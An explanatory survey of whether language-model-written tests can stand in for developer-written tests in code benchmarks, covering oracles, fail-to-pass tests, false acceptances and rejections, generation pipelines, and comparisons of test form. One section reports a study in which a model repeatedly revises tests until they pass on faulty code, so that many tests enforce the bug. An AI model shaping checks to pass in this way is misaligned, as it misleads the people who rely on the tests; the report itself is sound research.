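# Can model-generated tests replace developer-written tests in code benchmarks?

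## How do tests decide whether a code model's answer is correct?

A code benchmark measures how well language models write software by giving them programming tasks and grading their answers automatically. The grader usually runs tests on the model's program and records whether they pass. For a long time people wrote those tests, and many of them were open-source programmers who had written the tests for their own use. In many newer benchmarks a language model writes the tests, because this is cheap and works where a project has no usable tests. Whether model-written tests can fairly replace developer-written ones depends on what a test can establish and on what counts as replacement.

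A unit test is code that checks one small part of a program. Google uses the term for tests of fairly narrow scope, such as a single class or method. A unit test runs the code on an input and checks an assertion, which is a statement that must be true of the result. Suppose a function called `parse_date` should turn a text such as "2024-03-15" into a date, and raise an error if no such day exists. One unit test could call it on "2024-03-15" and assert that the month is 3. The test passes if the assertion is true, and fails if the assertion is false or the code crashes. A test suite is a collection of such tests.

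*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes the test oracle as the part of a test that decides whether the output is correct, and as the difficult part. A calendar can supply the right outputs for a program that works with dates, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. So testers rely on whatever they have: a written specification, an older version of the program, a second program that should agree with the first, or a person's judgement. Code benchmarks rely heavily on a reference solution, which is assumed to be correct.

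HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, checks a model's answers by running unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They argued against comparing the text of an answer with a reference solution, because a vast number of different programs do the same job. They also found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap.

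### From a merged pull request to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended this method from single functions to whole software projects. It was built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub that the project's maintainers review and may merge. Many pull requests answer an issue (a bug report or feature request), and many include new tests along with the fix.

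The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. In each pull request, changes to files with a testing word in their path became the tests, and all other changes became the reference solution (the "gold patch"). The team ran the tests before and after applying the reference solution. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

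A fail-to-pass test fails on the original codebase and passes after the patch is applied. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) writes exec(s, R) for the outcome of running test s on codebase R, and R∘X for the same codebase after patch X. Test s is fail-to-pass if exec(s, R) = F (fail) and exec(s, R∘X) = P (pass). Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, and they check behaviour that the patch should not change. Suppose a project's `parse_date` wrongly accepts 29 February 1900, and a developer fixes it. A test asserting that this date raises an error is fail-to-pass, while a test asserting that 15 March 2024 is parsed correctly is pass-to-pass because the function handled that date correctly before the fix too.

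The model receives the issue and the old code but never sees the tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The benchmark applies the model's patch and runs both groups of tests. Every listed test must pass, and a test missing from the output counts as failed. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the remaining 60%, only one test checks the requested change, alongside a median of 51 tests of existing behaviour.

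This method suits bug fixes better than new features. Tests for a new feature often call a function that the old code lacks, so the old code may not build with them. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) treats such a build failure as evidence that the feature was absent, and counts newly added tests as fail-to-pass if they pass once the feature is added. This lets the benchmark include more feature requests, but it may be unfair to models, which cannot guess the name a developer chose. When tests rely on such details, the pipeline adds the missing function signatures to the task description as hints.

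The usual score is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks whose tests all pass. Pass@1 is the same percentage when a model gets one attempt per task, and researchers often average it over several runs. In *E2E-SWE*, for example, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models four times each on 186 tasks that require building a whole software project from scratch, and the models' averages ranged from 11.7% to 67.7%. They gave no partial credit, arguing that one missing behaviour can make a program useless and that the share of tests passed depends partly on how finely the test author divided the requirements.

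Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per task, count the c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average the result over tasks. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Each additional attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass a weak test suite, so pass@k for large k depends more on the quality of the tests than pass@1 does.

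### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Suppose `parse_date` has two test suites. The first checks that the function accepts 29 February 2024 and raises an error for 29 February 2023. A model submits a version that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. This version wrongly accepts 29 February 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The first suite doesn't include a century year, so the faulty program passes, which is called a false acceptance.

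The second suite does include 1900, but it also asserts that the error message reads exactly "Invalid date: 1900-02-29". The description requires an error but doesn't specify its wording. Another model submits a correct parser whose message is "no such day", and the suite fails it, which is a false rejection.

| | The solution is correct | The solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The suite passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: the leap-year fault goes unnoticed |
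| **The suite fails it** | False rejection: right behaviour, unexpected error message | Correct rejection |

OpenAI describes a real example similar to the error-message case, a SWE-bench task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument, but the test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion the model cannot see. OpenAI's later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found many more tests that reject working solutions.

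The plain terms are clearer than the usual ones, which can have opposite meanings in different papers. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failure that the oracle reports as a pass. Wang and colleagues use it for a model's failure that is actually caused by a defect in the benchmark.

Because a solution must pass every test, adding a test to a suite can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. A bigger suite therefore tends to accept fewer wrong solutions, but each new test could also reject a correct one. These two errors can cancel out in the total score. If a model correctly solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the tests wrongly fail 10 of those solutions and wrongly pass 10 incorrect ones, the resolve rate is still 50% even though 20 verdicts are wrong.

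In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. A patch is plausible if it passes a particular test suite, and correct if it meets the requirement in every situation where the program should work. Any finite suite samples only some of those situations. They also note that a fail-to-pass test can distinguish the old code from the reference solution, but this doesn't establish what result it will give on another program.

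In an example from *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a test for a bug that stopped the web server Caddy from starting when a user listed several default addresses. The test failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution, as it should. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it required an error for an empty setting, which neither the issue nor the official tests call for. On other models' patches for the same bug, it rejected 66.2% of those that failed the official tests and accepted only 49.1% of those that passed them.

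The "truth" columns of the table are also less reliable than they look. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that every program has a single true oracle, since engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. A reference solution can also be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a task in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, where the original developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake. The developers later fixed it, but the benchmark was built from the earlier version, so a model that follows the stated requirements fails.

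### Who writes the tests, and what for

Benchmarks that grade models with developer-written tests use those tests for a purpose the developers did not have in mind. Developers write tests to protect their own projects. Google gives the purposes as preventing bugs and, after that, making engineers more productive. A developer who adds a test along with a fix has already written the fix, and has no reason to consider whether a very different one would also pass. Ding and colleagues note that developers design test suites to validate and maintain one codebase, so the suites may depend on private helper functions that a correct rewrite need not contain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* makes a similar point about pull requests, whose tests check one specific change and were never meant as a standard for every possible solution.

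Commissioned tests are written by experts who build a benchmark or are hired for it, specifically to judge solutions that do not exist yet. In principle, these tests should assert only what the task description promises. HumanEval is the classic example. Chen and colleagues wrote its problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published exercises. According to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the newer benchmark DeepSWE has software engineers write both tasks and tests from scratch for a similar reason. This work takes experts' time, and they can still miss an edge case such as the year 1900 as easily as anyone else.

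A language model doesn't maintain a project, so what its tests check depends on its instructions and on any filter that decides which tests to keep. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* presents SessionFarmer, a system that turns recorded sessions between developers and coding agents into tasks. Those sessions rarely come with usable tests, so SessionFarmer generates some and refines them against mutants, which are copies of a program with a deliberate fault, and against a blind solver. Other pipelines give the model different material and take the expected results from elsewhere. The strengths and blind spots of model-generated tests depend on these choices.

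These categories of test author overlap. For E2E-SWE, a model drafts test suites of hundreds or thousands of lines, and a software engineer reviews them, looks for gaps and makes the judgement calls. Results about unreviewed model-generated tests may therefore not apply to these suites.

### Four meanings of "stand in"

The claim that generated tests can replace developer-written ones could mean that the two kinds of tests are similar in form (length, naming and assertions), detect faults equally well, pass and fail the same solutions, or rank models in the same order.

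Mughal and Bilal point out that two assertions can have identical syntax even though one is based on a written specification and the other on a model's guess. An assertion that `parse_date` returns a date for 29 February 1900 has the same form as one for 29 February 2000, but only the second is correct, because 1900 was not a leap year.

A test suite that rejects every patch catches every fault, but it also gives the wrong verdict on every correct patch. Lu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they compared tests written by 12 coding agents across 619 tasks, treating the official tests' verdicts as correct. The agent whose tests rejected the most wrong patches, 88.57% on average, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Those tests might be good enough for finding bugs, but they reject too many correct patches to be used for grading.

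A generated test suite can agree with developer-written tests on more verdicts than another suite does and still rank models less accurately. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50, and the developer-written tests score both correctly. If one generated suite wrongly rejects a fifth of each model's correct solutions, the scores drop to 48 and 40. That changes 22 verdicts, but A still leads. If another suite wrongly rejects 12 of A's correct solutions and none of B's, perhaps because A's solutions word error messages in an unusual way, only 12 verdicts change, but B now leads 50 to 48.

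## How does a model write tests, and where do the expected results come from?

A language model can easily write test inputs. Asked to test `parse_date`, it will offer an ordinary date, an empty string, 29 February and perhaps a thirteenth month. Expected results are harder, and a single wrong one can make a suite reject every correct program. Mughal and Bilal point out that identical assertions can have quite different grounds, which is a good reason to sort the methods by where the expected result comes from. Most benchmark builders get the expected result by running a program they trust. Others have the model work it out from a description of the task.

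### Recording what a trusted solution returns

In *EffiBench*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024) measured the speed and memory use of model-written code on 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise algorithms. For each problem, they took a top-rated human solution and had GPT-3.5-turbo write a short program to generate tests. The program makes random inputs, runs the human solution on each one and stores the output as the expected result. The model determines what kinds of input are tested but does not predict the outputs.

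One of the problems asks for the length of the longest stretch of a text in which no character repeats. For "abca" the answer is 3. The generator for this problem draws up to ten random letters and digits. In about 80% of such texts no character repeats, so the right answer is the length of the whole text, and a faulty program that always returns that length would pass. A suite of 100 tests would almost certainly include some of the other 20%, which expose the fault. But four in five tests can't detect this mistake, even though their expected results are correct, because their inputs are badly chosen.

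Huang and colleagues chose this design partly because direct prediction worked badly. They asked four OpenAI models to write complete test cases, including the expected outputs, and checked these against the human solutions. The share of correct test cases ranged from 5.9% for an early GPT-3.5-turbo to 14.3% for GPT-4-turbo. Models have since improved so much that these figures are only of historical interest, but builders of newer benchmarks still mostly run code to get their expected results.

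In EffiBench people wrote the reference solutions. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, had a model write those too, and produced 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. Their pipeline reverses the usual order, in which the problem comes before the solution:

1. A model, DeepSeek-V3, takes a piece of real code from GitHub and rewrites it as a self-contained solution. It also writes test inputs: up to three simple ones, which solvers will see as examples, and at least seven hidden ones that include edge cases.
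2. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs.
3. The model turns the recorded inputs and outputs into assertions. Its instructions forbid it to add or change a test case.
4. The model reads the solution and the tests and writes the task description.
5. Filters remove tasks that a weaker model solves in all ten of its attempts, and tasks whose tests, in the judgement of another model, don't match the description.

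This procedure guarantees that at least one program passes every test, but not that the description tells a solver enough to write another that passes. Six professional annotators checked tasks in six of the languages and judged 87.6% of them valid, with rates from 83.5% in Python to 93.3% in Shell. The most common defect was an incomplete description. Some tests called a function not named in the description, and others expected a particular sentence as output in an edge case. These defects cause false rejections, as the unexpected error message did in the `parse_date` example.

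The 87.6% figure also comes from a somewhat lenient review. The annotators assumed that each description was right, did not penalise tests for missing edge cases, and read a model's critique of the tests before deciding. The figure is therefore little evidence about false acceptances. Starting from the solution creates another difficulty. A person who sets a problem usually has some behaviour in mind before anyone writes code. Here nobody asked for the behaviour in advance, so the expected result in an odd case is whatever the model's code returned.

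### Running two functions side by side

A stored output works well when the result is a number or a piece of text, so the instructions for AutoCodeBench require outputs that the program can write as plain data. Functions in real software often return complicated objects, or depend on files, databases and outside services. Equivalence testing can be more convenient for these functions. The test runs the original function and the new one on the same input and asserts that they behave the same way, so nobody has to predict or store an expected result.

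*RepoST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used equivalence testing to turn functions from GitHub projects into coding tasks. The main obstacle was running the code, since installing a whole project with its dependencies is difficult for both people and models, so *RepoST* isolated one function at a time. A program traced which other parts of the project the function calls, directly or indirectly, and a model gathered these parts into a single script with as little editing as possible. Only the outside packages that the function needs then have to be installed.

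If the function contacts an outside service, the model writes a mock object that imitates the service. In one example, the function sends a prompt to a commercial language model. The mock returns the word "mock_" followed by the prompt, so the function can run unchanged without a real call. This makes the test cheap and repeatable, but the test may also reject working solutions. If the mock offers only the operation that the original function uses, a new function that gets the same result through another operation of the real service will fail.

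Xie and colleagues put the resulting scripts through several checks:

- The original function has to pass its own tests. If it doesn't, a model gets the error message and tries to repair the script.
- Each test script has to call the function and contain at least three assertions.
- In the evaluation set, the tests have to reach 100% branch coverage, which means that every outcome of every decision in the function occurs at least once. A model adds tests for any branch that is missing.
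- The copied function has to have the same syntactic structure as the original. For the larger training set, a model's judgement that the two do the same thing is enough.
- A model judges whether the tests really verify the function, because a test can run every line and assert nothing.

Three graduate students then repeated two of the model's judgements on 20 examples. They agreed with GPT-4o on 9 of the 10 test scripts it had approved, but approved 4 of the 10 it had rejected. On this tiny sample, the filter let few bad tests through but discarded some good ones, which is acceptable when GitHub can supply more functions.

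In another small trial, nine computer science students tried to write 27 of the functions and succeeded with 81.5% of them. Some failures came from unfamiliar libraries, and others occurred because the surrounding code didn't fully show what the function was meant to do. The second problem is particularly serious for equivalence testing, which counts a function as correct if it behaves like the original. A solver who can't see the original has to infer all of its behaviour on the tested inputs, including any oddities.

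### Generators, validators and checkers

Programming contest problems have strict limits on the input. One problem might require, for instance, that a list of tasks have no circular dependencies. Contest sites publish their problems and many solutions but usually keep the tests secret, so anyone who wants to grade models on these problems has to make new tests.

The older dataset CodeContests generated tests by mutation, which means altering existing inputs (EvalPlus used a similar method to extend HumanEval). Mutation doesn't ensure that the new inputs stay within the problem's limits. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) checked the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs. On an invalid input, a correct program may crash or print nonsense, and the reference solution's output may be nonsense too. Comparing the two then doesn't show whether the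 program is correct, and can easily lead to a correct program being rejected.

For CodeContests+, models write separate programs for different parts of the work. The first, a generator, produces inputs of a requested size and type. Before writing it, a model reads the problem, lists the limits, and considers what mistakes contestants are likely to make. The model also supplies about 20 commands for running the generator, from small cases to large ones. A generator can produce inputs that are too large for a model to write directly, such as a network with a million points, in ten lines of code.

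A validator program then checks each input against the limits in the problem statement. If an input breaks a limit, the validator reports which limit, and the model revises its generator. The reference solution then runs on the valid inputs to produce the expected outputs, much as in EffiBench.

Some problems have many right answers, so a recorded output is not enough. Suppose the task is to order jobs so that each comes after the ones it depends on. With n jobs there can be as many as n! valid orders, far too many to store. A model therefore writes a checker, a program that reads the input and the submitted order and verifies that every dependency is respected. Because the model bases the checker on the problem statement, the checker can accept answers that differ from the reference solution's. This also adds a source of error, since the model may misread the statement.

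Validators have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested each validator on the sample inputs printed in the problem, which catches validators that are too strict. They had no automatic way to detect validators that fail to check a limit, so they acknowledge that a few invalid inputs get through.

In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such errors by having the model write several candidates and keeping the best one. For the validator, the model first writes 40 labelled inputs, 10 valid and 30 almost valid. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. The system selects the checker in a similar way, using 40 examples of right and subtly wrong outputs. This should catch careless slips but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the same model writes both the candidates and the examples used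 to choose between them.

To catch different kinds of fault, AutoCode's generators produce every possible small input, which covers basic edge cases; random and extreme values, which can make numbers overflow; and inputs that force a badly designed algorithm to exceed the time limit.

In interactive problems, the submitted program exchanges messages with the grader, so a fixed list of inputs isn't enough to test it. The model makes faulty copies of the reference solution by adding small errors, and writes three candidate graders. The system gives priority to graders that accept the reference solution, and among those it keeps the one that rejects the most faulty copies.

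Zhou and colleagues also had the model invent new problems, for which no trusted solution exists. The model writes two solutions, one efficient and one a slow but simple brute-force program, and the system accepts the problem only if both give the same output on every test. Human experts found 94% of the accepted problems to be correct. The comparison works because programs built on different algorithms seldom contain the same coding error. They can still share a misreading of the problem, since one model wrote both.

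### Working out the answer from a description

A model can also derive expected results from the task description alone. Chou and colleagues give the example of KodCode, a synthetic collection of Python tasks. A model writes the question, the solution and complete test cases, and a self-verification step checks them against each other. For tasks based on GitHub issues, the issue serves as the description. This went wrong in Lu and colleagues' test for the web server Caddy, where the model required an error for an empty setting that the issue never mentioned.

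The function `parse_date` shows how the errors differ. Suppose its reference solution treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. One test suite uses this solution's output as its expected results. For another suite, a model derives the expected results from the task description. It applies the rule that century years are not leap years but omits the exception for years divisible by 400.

| Input | What the description requires | Recorded from the reference solution | Derived by the model |
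|---|---|---|---|
| "2024-03-15" | 15 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
| "1900-02-29" | An error | **29 February 1900** (wrong) | An error |
| "2000-02-29" | 29 February 2000 | 29 February 2000 | **An error** (wrong) |
| "2024-3-15" | Not stated | 15 March 2024 | An error |

The recorded suite reproduces a bug in the reference solution. It expects a date for 29 February 1900, so it rejects every correct parser and accepts one with the same bug. The description doesn't mention months written with one digit, but the reference solution happens to accept them, so the recorded suite also rejects a stricter parser. The derived suite has the right expected result for 1900 but the wrong one for 2000. For the one-digit month, the model had to guess the expected result, and it guessed the opposite of what the reference solution does.

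A plain mistake like the one about 2000 is easy to find because the reference solution fails the test. Benchmark builders therefore often discard any test that the reference solution doesn't pass. In this example, that filter removes the wrong test for 2000 and the guess about one-digit months. It also removes the test for 1900, the only one of the four that could have revealed the bug. Only the test for 15 March 2024 remains in the derived suite, and almost any parser would pass it.

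The filter removes every test that contradicts the reference solution, but the tests that remain may check very little. A bug in the reference solution will usually go untested if the model wrote its assertions without seeing that solution. If the model did see the code, it may have treated the bug as intended behaviour and written a test that requires it.

### Do models test what the code should do, or what it does?

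*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) looked for this kind of copying in 24 open-source Java projects. The researchers showed a model a method, a test with its assertion removed, and a candidate assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In some cases they had planted a fault in the method. A correct assertion stays correct when the method is faulty, so a model that based its answers on the intended behaviour would accept correct assertions equally often with and without the fault.

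All four models accepted a smaller share of correct assertions when shown faulty code than when shown correct code. The drop appeared with every version of the prompt and ranged from about 6 to 16 percentage points. When the prompt included the whole class and its documentation, GPT-4o-mini's acceptance rate fell from 60.3% with correct code to 46.6% with faulty code, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 55.2% to 39.0%. Some rates were below 50% even with correct code because the general-purpose models tended to reject assertions of any kind, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

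The models did use hints about the code's purpose when they had them. A developer's test may have a name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which almost specifies the expected result. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. This suggests that models rely on the code partly because they lack better evidence of what it should do.

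All the models in the study are now old. Its evidence of copying is also limited to models judging assertions, because the models wrote their own assertions only for correct code.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had a newer model write whole tests for faulty code. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They made 60,780 mutants of the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect. Each remaining mutant represents a bug that a developer might have merged without noticing.

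Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the difference between them, but never the correct version. Its task was to write a test that ran the changed lines. If the test failed on the faulty code, the model saw the result and could revise the test, for up to six turns in all. Generation tools normally discard a test that still fails after this, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept such tests in order to study them. They ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code, with these results:

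| Outcome of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault outnumbered tests that revealed it by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5, depending on the project. The usual filter, which keeps only tests that pass on the code it is given, would discard every test that reveals the fault. Of the tests it kept, about 11% for Qiskit, 21% for SciPy and 29% for pandas would enforce the fault.

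Some of these tests look absurd to a human reader. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function in its default form raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests required some error. A developer whose test failed on an ordinary call would probably have asked whether the code was broken. The generation procedure has no such step, because it treats the code as correct and revises any test that fails.

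The percentages therefore reflect the whole procedure, not just the model's predictions of the correct results. Some tests may have been right at first and changed only because the model had to make them pass. Haiku is also a small model, and a stronger one might detect more faults. Most importantly, the percentages apply to code that already contains a fault, so they can't be used to estimate how many tests in an ordinary benchmark are wrong.

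In a benchmark, the reference solution takes the place of the faulty code. Tests that copy a correct solution enforce at worst some accidental behaviour. But a model that reads a wrong solution, like the one with the reversed "is not one of" operator in SWE-Bench Pro, may well write tests that require the mistake, as the project's own developers did. Hiding the reference solution while the model writes its assertions prevents direct copying, but the reference solution then fails more of the tests, and someone has to examine those failures to find out whether the test or the solution is wrong.

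## Do generated tests look different from developer-written ones?

A distribution gap is a systematic difference between generated and developer-written tests, either in their form or in what they check. Form is easier to study because a program can count lines and assertions without running the tests. Researchers have also compared the wording of both kinds of test and searched them for common design flaws. The size of the gap depends heavily on the conditions under which the model wrote its tests.

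### Counting lines, assertions and inputs

Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, found a large gap when they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests with human-written ones on 52 Python tasks. Of these, 29 came from past bugs in open-source projects and 15 from two small libraries, and the projects' own tests served as the human side. For the other 8, a researcher wrote the tests, so a small part of the comparison concerns commissioned tests. The averages were:

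| | Human-written tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9.6 | 31.0 |
| Assertions | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Distinct inputs | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Tests with a docstring (a description inside the code) | 0% | 65.5% |
| Line coverage (share of the program's lines that run) | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Branch coverage | 75.2% | 82.1% |

The generated tests were three times as long as the human-written ones. They contained more assertions in total but fewer per line, with one for every 5.6 lines compared with one for every 3. The docstring figure of 65.5% probably covers only the 29 bug tasks, since it matches 19 out of 29 and no whole number out of 52. The two differences in coverage are small enough to be due to chance.

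The tests also differed in technique. Simple assertions made up 72% of the human-written tests and 14% of the generated ones. Parametrised tests, which run the same check on a list of inputs, made up 24% of Gemini's tests and 10% of the human-written ones. Another 41% of Gemini's tests combined several techniques. Some of this difference may come from the prompt, which asked for exactly one test function and so favoured tests that pack in many cases.

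One of the tasks was a function from the video downloader youtube-dl that reads subtitle times such as "7s". The human-written test has five one-line assertions. The generated test is over three times as long and includes comments about the suspected bug. It requires ".5s" to mean half a second because, according to a comment, this "could be a valid" time expression. That is a guess, and comparing the tests' line and assertion counts doesn't show whether it is correct.

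On the 29 bugs, the generated tests detected 20 faults (69.0%) and the developer-written tests detected 5 (17.2%). A test counted as detecting a fault if it was fail-to-pass. But the model had seen the bug fix. For each task, the system stored the patch, the surrounding code and related test material, and added to the prompt the three documents that best matched the function's vocabulary. The developers had written their tests before the bug or independently of it. The result therefore shows that a model that knows about a bug can usually write a test for it, which is useful while fixing that bug, but not that models are better at finding unknown faults. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a direct comparison would need human testers with the same information.

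*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured the content of tests rather than their size, by scanning about 205,000 test files from pull requests for edge cases. The scan looked for `None`, 0, −1, an empty string or an empty collection passed directly to a function. It would therefore count `parse_date("")` as an edge case but miss `parse_date("1900-02-29")`, which is the call that exposes the leap-year fault. Files by coding agents scored 0.62 for variety and human-written files scored 0.32, but the score counts kinds of value per file, so longer files have an advantage.

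Jhanglani and colleagues also classified assertions, and rated as strong 88.1% of those written by humans and 85.4% of those written by agents. An assertion is strong if, for instance, it compares the result with a specific value. A strong assertion can still be wrong, such as one that 29 February 1900 is a valid date.

### Tests in real projects

The gap is much smaller when a coding agent works inside a project, where it can read and imitate the existing tests and a developer usually reviews the result. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written test methods in nine TypeScript projects. Agpent-written tests had a median of 12 lines and 2 assertions, and human-written tests had a median of 11 lines and 1 assertion. The longest tests differed most, with 699 lines for humans and 87 for agents. Agents also used slightly less branching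 logic. However, any method with even one human-written line counted as human, so the human group includes agents' tests that a developer had edited.

Coding agents also seem to add mock objects to tests more often. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a project) in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. The study identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock" or "fake" in the code's names. This method would miss a hand-written stand-in called `InMemoryDatabase`, so different naming habits could explain part of the difference.

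More generally, a comparison that pools many projects can mix up the effect of the agent with the effect of the project if agents are most common in projects with unusual testing habits. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. In the pooled data, 60.1% of pull requests with agent involvement changed test code, as did 59.4% of those without. Among pull requests of the same size within a typical project, the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%. The pooled data hid this difference because agents were concentrated in projects that test less. An earlier study from the same team, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), had pooled its data and found tests about equally common in both kinds of pull request.

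Milanese and colleagues then compared the form of about 397,000 newly added test methods, again within projects and, for every measure except length, at equal length. Tests from pull requests with agent involvement averaged 12.1 lines, and the others averaged 12.5. Among tests with at least one assertion, those from pull requests with agent involvement averaged 2.39 assertions, and the others averaged 2.36. The numbers of classes and methods under test were also nearly the same. The researchers found no significant difference in the use of mocks, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

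The only consistent difference was that fewer of the agents' tests lacked a check in the test itself (6.4%, compared with 10.6% of the human-written tests). This may be partly an artefact, because the count ignored checks inside helper functions, which the human-written tests called somewhat more often.

These results are compatible with the threefold difference in length that Vathana and colleagues found. Developers had accepted every pull request in the Java study and may have rewritten or rejected odd-looking tests. The form of tests also varied more between projects than between agents and developers, perhaps because agents follow local conventions. Most pipelines that generate tests for benchmarks have no such reviewer and no reason to match a project's style. Their tests may well look more like Gemini's, but the Java study shows that a large gap is avoidable.

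### Comparing the text

Instead of counting features, one can measure how closely the text of a generated test matches that of a developer's test for the same code. Jain and Le Goues (2025), in *TestForge*, used three such measures:

- CodeBLEU combines several comparisons: shared sequences of words, shared keywords of the programming language, similar syntax, and similar movement of values between variables.
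- ROUGE is based on the longest series of words and symbols that occurs in both texts in the same order.
- Edit similarity counts the single-character changes that would turn one text into the other, divides by the total number of characters and subtracts the result from 1.

TestForge is an agent that drafts a test file, runs it, and improves it using error messages and the lines the tests didn't reach. Jain and Le Goues ran it with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 1,210 files from 11 large Python projects. Its tests' similarity to the developers' tests was 32.1% on CodeBLEU, 23.0% on ROUGE and 27.0% on edit similarity. They also compared it with other tools on 45 files. CAT-LM is a small language model trained to write tests. Pynguin and CodaMosa search for inputs that reach more of the code, and CodaMosa also uses a language model when the search stalls.

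| Source of the tests | CodeBLEU | ROUGE | Edit similarity | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestForge | 33.3% | 29.3% | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 35.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| CAT-LM | 29.6% | 4.8% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Pynguin | 18.2% | 9.7% | 14.2% | 4.2% |
| CodaMosa | 11.3% | 10.0% | 17.5% | 2.7% |

Tests from TestForge and GPT-4o were closer to the developers' tests than those from the search-based tools. Pynguin's output shows why, with names such as `test_case_0` and `var_0` that developers would be unlikely to choose. But a similarity score of about 30% is hard to interpret without a score for two developers who independently tested the same file. They would also choose different names, inputs and layouts, so we can't tell how much of the difference is specific to models.

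Textual similarity is also a poor guide to whether tests work. None of CAT-LM's tests passed on the code they were written for, yet its CodeBLEU score was close to TestForge's. On the full set of files, TestForge detected 33.8% of mutants and a single GPT-4o prompt detected only 18.4%, but their CodeBLEU scores were almost the same (32.1% and 31.8%). Similarly, changing 1900 to 2000 in `assertRaises(ValueError, parse_date, "1900-02-29")` alters two of the line's 50 characters, so the edit similarity is 96%, but the original test is correct and the edited one fails every correct parser.

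### Test smells

A test smell is a design choice that tends to make a test harder to understand or change. One example is assertion roulette, where a test has several assertions without messages, so a developer can't easily tell which one failed. Another is the magic number, an unexplained number in a test. Detection programs find smells by matching patterns in the code, so they would flag even a harmless number, such as the 3 in an assertion that the month in "2024-03-15" is 3.

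In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had older models (GPT-4o, Amazon Q Developer and Llama 3.3) write tests for HumanEval problems, and detected 512 test smells. The most common were test cases that didn't belong together (41.2%) and assertion roulette (24.2%). The counts depended strongly on the prompt. GPT-4o's tests had 62 smells when the prompt included the code and 123 when it included only a description, whereas Llama's had fewer with the description. The study didn't include developer-written tests, so it can't show whether models' tests have more smells than people's.

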